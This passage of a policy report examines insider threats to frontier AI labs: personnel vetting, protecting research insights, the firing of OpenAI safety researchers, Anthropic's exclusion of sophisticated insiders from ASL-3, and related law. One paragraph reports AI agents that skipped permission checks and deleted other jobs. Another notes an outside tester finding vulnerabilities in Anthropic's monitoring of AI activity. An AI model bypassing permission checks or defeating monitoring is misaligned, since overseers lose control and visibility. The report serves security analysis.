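The objections are serious, though. Clearance investigations can take months, and they count foreign relatives as a concern, so the burden would fall mostly on immigrants. Some excellent researchers would refuse to take part or would leave to work in another country, possibly for a rival. A government could also abuse the power to decide who may work on frontier AI.

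Vetting only the 20 people who can copy the weights would provide most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost of vetting a whole research staff. A government would probably have to create a new process for this, because ordinary clearances are for people who need classified information, and a company's weights are not normally classified.

### Secrets that fit in a head

A small vetted group would do much less to protect research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's approach from weights to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who learned three years' worth of such improvements could therefore reach the same performance with roughly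 a twentieth of the computing power.

An insight may be short enough to explain in one conversation. It also exists in many places, in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. In the defense study, ten of the 45 people whose methods were known had memorized the information.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways for insights to leak. The people they consulted rated human intelligence and weaknesses in personnel and procedures as highly feasible routes for every grade of attacker, including amateurs. RAND's experts had given the two lowest grades of attacker at most a 20% chance of stealing weights through bribery or extortion. The difference makes sense because an amateur can't steal terabytes of data but can listen to a researcher talking too freely at a conference. Many such leaks involve no disloyalty, so vetting would do little to prevent them.

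The main defense is compartmentalization, dividing up the work so that few people know the whole of any important method. At the third of the report's five levels, the company adds an insider threat program and formal rules for classifying information. The top two levels can include vetting to government standards and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, some of which may be impossible without government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting insights to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, since the rules would apply to ordinary conversations. A company may sensibly choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its insights.

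### Leak investigations and safety dissent

Rules about whom researchers may talk to also affect people who think their company is doing something dangerous. On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

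OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, "breaking the trust essential to our work" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company has a sound security argument. If each employee may decide which secrets to share and with whom, the company has no control over its secrets, and the recipient may have much weaker defenses. Recruiters also pose as campaigners, so an employee can be wrong about who is asking.

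On the other side of the argument, Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, sees the dismissals as raising questions about oversight of the company and independent testing. Safety researchers are often the first to know that a model has failed a test or that managers have ignored a warning. If they may tell only those managers, outsiders have to rely on the company's own account. The dismissals may also discourage colleagues from raising concerns through any channel, including the ones that an insider threat program depends on.

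OpenAI's statement doesn't establish what these three people shared, why they shared it, or whether they had already tried to raise it inside the company. Whether OpenAI treated them fairly depends on those facts.

Obama's order bars government insider threat programs from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. Private employees have narrower protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain staff at AI developers who report catastrophic risks to their superiors or to state or federal authorities, but it doesn't give the same protection to those who report to a private safety organization.

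A company could fill some of this gap itself. It could name in advance the outside bodies that staff may approach with safety concerns, and require those bodies to protect the information they receive. It could also require someone outside the management chain to approve any leak investigation of an employee who has recently raised such a concern. Employees would then have a legitimate way to get an outside opinion, and the company would have a much stronger case against anyone who bypassed that route.

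## What AI companies have promised and done

AI companies have published commitments to protect their weights and described some of the controls they use, but have released very little evidence from outside tests. A commitment shows what a company is willing to be held to. Controls in use give some protection, though usually only the company knows how many exceptions it makes. An outside test can show whether a control would stop anyone, provided the testers get real access and may publish their findings.

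### Which insiders Anthropic promised to stop

Anthropic has published enough to trace its position on insiders over several years. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, ties security and other safeguards to the capabilities of its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the early versions committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

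In October 2024 Anthropic described its planned security for the third level, ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) still lists these plans on its policy page, where it calls them non-binding. The plans included an insider threat program that would encourage staff to report risks, several levels of internal clearance, and multi-party authorization for access to the weights. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders and to have outside testers simulate an insider attack.

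The company activated ASL-3 in May 2025 for its new model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) puts "basic" insiders in scope, along with criminal hackers, terrorists and corporate spies. "Sophisticated" insiders are out of scope, and so is any insider working for a state. Anthropic defines the two terms by access:

- A basic insider "does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights".
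- A sophisticated insider "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems.

These definitions classify insiders by their access, not their skill. An unskilled engineer who can request a login to a server that holds the weights counts as sophisticated, while a skilled thief in the sales department who can't counts as basic. The ASL-3 commitment therefore covers employees who would have to break into the systems that hold the weights, but not those who already have access or can request it.

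The name ASL-3 is also easy to confuse with SL3, a level on RAND's scale. SL3 is meant to stop an engineer with access who acts alone or for criminals, but ASL-3 does not cover that threat.

The definition also doesn't specify who employs the insider. Anthropic offers Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so some of those companies' staff could plausibly count as sophisticated insiders. Anthropic requires such partners to have their own protections against insider threats.

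### How the exclusion grew and the reason for it changed

| Date | Insiders Anthropic excluded | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 14, 2025 | "Highly sophisticated" insiders compromised by a state | |
| May 14, 2025 | All sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state | The threats that ASL-3 addresses don't call for protection against them |
| February 2026 | Sophisticated insiders, and insiders recruited by a state that targets Anthropic | Stopping sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had yet achieved |
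| August 2026 | Sophisticated insiders | No frontier developer meets the bar |

Anthropic widened the exclusion the same month it activated ASL-3. It argued that the weapons risk it was worried about required many people to get an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the model, so they added little to the overall risk.

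The argument about numbers is weaker than it looks, because one employee who posts the weights online gives an unguarded copy to everyone who downloads them, as the LLaMA leak showed in 2023. The argument is stronger if the thief would keep the copy private, as a competitor might.

By February 2026, Anthropic was giving a different reason. In its first risk report, which assessed the dangers of its models and the state of its defenses, it wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders required security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". This reason is more candid than the first, and more worrying. Leaving out protection that isn't needed is a sensible saving, but if the company can't yet provide it, the public is carrying a risk that the company would like to reduce.

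Excluded insiders still face Anthropic's approval rule and its limits on outgoing data. The company simply doesn't claim that these controls would stop them.

### The policy now in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8.

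Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. For models that could automate AI research, it plans to collect logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders", whether human or AI.

The industry recommendations go much further. Once models can automate AI research, even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access should not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. The controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive, and security should roughly match RAND's SL4. But Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own, because if one company slowed down while others continued, the only effect might be that less careful developers take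 the lead.

Anthropic makes some conditional commitments. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match one of its highly capable models, it will delay development as needed to contain the risk. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that it could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily by delaying anything. The second commitment could gradually spread good controls through the industry, but only if companies reveal enough about their security for others to copy it.

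Version 3.4 also applies least privilege to Anthropic's unredacted risk reports. Anthropic used to promise these reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions, citing the company's growth and the need to compartmentalize sensitive information. This probably makes a leak less likely, but it also leaves fewer employees able to notice if the public version omits something important, and Anthropic relies on those employees to report such omissions.

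Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. It also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its security works. Anthropic must get a full external review of a risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and has redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions. It must also arrange a review of all or part of a report, which may stay private, whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one.

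### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company again put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws. The company said that no frontier developer, itself included, could meet a security standard that covered these attackers.

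Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect. New data centers give attackers more targets, and some cloud providers have weaker security than others. Models are also improving faster than defenses. And as the company makes it harder to misuse its models through ordinary accounts, or to train a rival model on their answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

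Anthropic's February and August risk reports list the same ten controls, including approval by a second person and hourly logins for the most powerful accounts. In February, Anthropic marked a redaction in its description of only one control, the approval rule. In August, it redacted caveats on six without identifying which ones. Outsiders can't tell whether it found more weaknesses or became more honest about old ones. Withholding the details is reasonable, because a list of weak points would help a thief.

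One incident shows that Anthropic was far from logging everything. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic learned of the deletion from the missing jobs. It believes the deletion was an accident but has no monitoring record to check this against. Its new controls would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of its sensitive machines.

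Software caused this incident, and nothing was stolen. It is relevant to human insider threats because an engineer copying files on the same machines might also have left no record.

Anthropic has let at least one outsider test a related control, its monitoring of AI activity. In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat this monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The test provided evidence that commitments can't, but it didn't cover the controls on people who can reach the weights. Anthropic has also hired auditors and penetration testers, who attack a system to find its flaws, to check its wider security. It said in 2025 that earlier audits had produced "important suggestions" for the design of ASL-3. It also holds standard security certificates, which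 are useful but don't show that its defenses would stop a determined engineer.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises the company for publishing so many of its own failures but objects to its staying at ASL-3 when the theft of its newest model would be "extremely bad". Both points seem right. The disclosures are the main reason outsiders can criticize Anthropic in such detail, and a company that published less might easily look safer than it is.

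### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The frameworks of the other two leading developers offer less detail on insiders. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) uses RAND's scale, recommending security at roughly SL2 for models that could give significant help with chemical or biological weapons, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Since SL2's threat model excludes insiders, the weapons threshold alone would not require much protection against them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) lists measures such as layered defenses and least privilege but does not distinguish between basic and sophisticated insiders as Anthropic does, which makes its commitment nominally broader but harder to check.

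Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees had been warning managers about security lapses since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Staff took their concerns to top executives and the board, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

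One complaint about least privilege was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could open it could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository was large and confusing, which may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. AI tools for employees can also make a malicious insider more productive. Prosecutors allege that the engineer accused of bugging a conference room used one to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

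OpenAI replies that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain its weights. The complaint is therefore stronger evidence about how OpenAI protects research secrets than about how it protects weights. The sources were also describing practices over several years, some of which have changed. According to one of them, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure in August 2026. A company usually moves that many engineers only if it thinks its security is far behind.

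Companies are also hiring people who have worked on espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report of November 24, 2026, that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

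Some companies have also restricted access within their offices. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces", and separates visitor meeting rooms from private ones. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers protect conversations and screens better than they protect weights, which an employee could try to copy from a desk they are allowed to use.

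Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. It gives one reason in its stock-market filing, where it says it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue. It also warns that states or competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. The false applications have already happened, whereas the risks companies list in such filings tend to be hypothetical. For most attackers, getting their own candidate hired is harder than bribing an employee, but attempts may still be common because applying takes little effort and a failed applicant can try again under another name.

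### The reviews of December 2026

The closest thing to an outside assessment came on December 4, 2026, when the Financial Times cited security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, as reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). According to the same article, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said that neither was "even fully" at SL3.

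Anthropic disputes the description of the assessments and says that RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems. Lack of access is a serious limitation, because a reviewer who works from public documents and interviews may grade a company too low by missing a control it keeps secret, or too high by crediting one that staff routinely bypass.

Anthropic's own definitions, however, support the reviewers on insiders. SL3 covers an engineer with access who acts alone, and Anthropic has repeatedly declined to claim that it can stop one. Its controls might work better than it claims, but until someone inspects them, there is little reason to assume so. OpenAI has published less, so its grade depends more on the unnamed sources.

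### What better security would cost

RAND wrote in 2024 that companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they prioritized them. These included keeping the weights in fewer places, cutting the number of people with access and setting up insider threat programs. More than two years later, the two leading companies are reportedly still at or below the first security level meant to stop insiders. Either the work is harder than RAND thought, or the companies have not given it enough priority.

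A shortage of security staff is only part of the explanation. RAND suggests a security team of about two dozen people, or 5% of staff, at SL3 and about 100 people at SL4. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, which met RAND's guideline for SL3 but was near the bottom of the 5–10% range Anthropic had expected to need. At the same share, a company with more than about 1,900 employees would have the 100 people suggested for SL4.

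The larger burden is probably the time everyone else loses. If new rules took up 5% of 1,000 researchers' working time, the company would lose the equivalent of 50 researchers. It would also fall behind any competitor without such rules. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in such a tense race.

Competition explains this behavior but does less to excuse it. A company whose weights are stolen loses much of its lead, so it has selfish reasons to protect them. But those reasons are not strong enough, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people outside the company. OpenAI's decision to reassign a quarter of its production engineers also suggests that managers can find the staff when they think the danger is great enough.

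Companies have a much better excuse for missing the higher security levels than for missing SL3. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would take help from the national-security community. A company can't be blamed for failing to stop a top-priority state operation when the tools to stop it don't exist.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what AI companies say about the risks and what they spend on security. She thinks they could do much more and that governments should require it. A rule that applied to every company would at least ease the competitive problem, since no company would fall behind by obeying it.

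### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer or modification by "internal or external parties". The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its framework. Because companies write their own frameworks, a company that openly leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope may be complying fully. Promising to stop them creates a legal risk, so the law could discourage ambitious promises.

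The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. An employee could copy a frontier model without triggering that duty. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) defines these incidents more broadly, to include any unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights. This is better for security because other companies could be warned about how the thief got in before the stolen model hurts anyone.

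The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a chapter on safety and security. Companies that sign the chapter agree to state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. They also agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, and to train staff to recognize and report insider threats. The code is voluntary, and signatories may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims.

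None of these provisions requires a company to reach a level such as SL3 or to let outsiders test whether an engineer with access could take the weights. A government could require such a test and publish only the grade. That would answer Anthropic's objection to the RAND reviews and let the public judge a company's security without seeing the redacted details. The testers would learn where each company is weak, so they would need at least as much vetting as the company's own staff.
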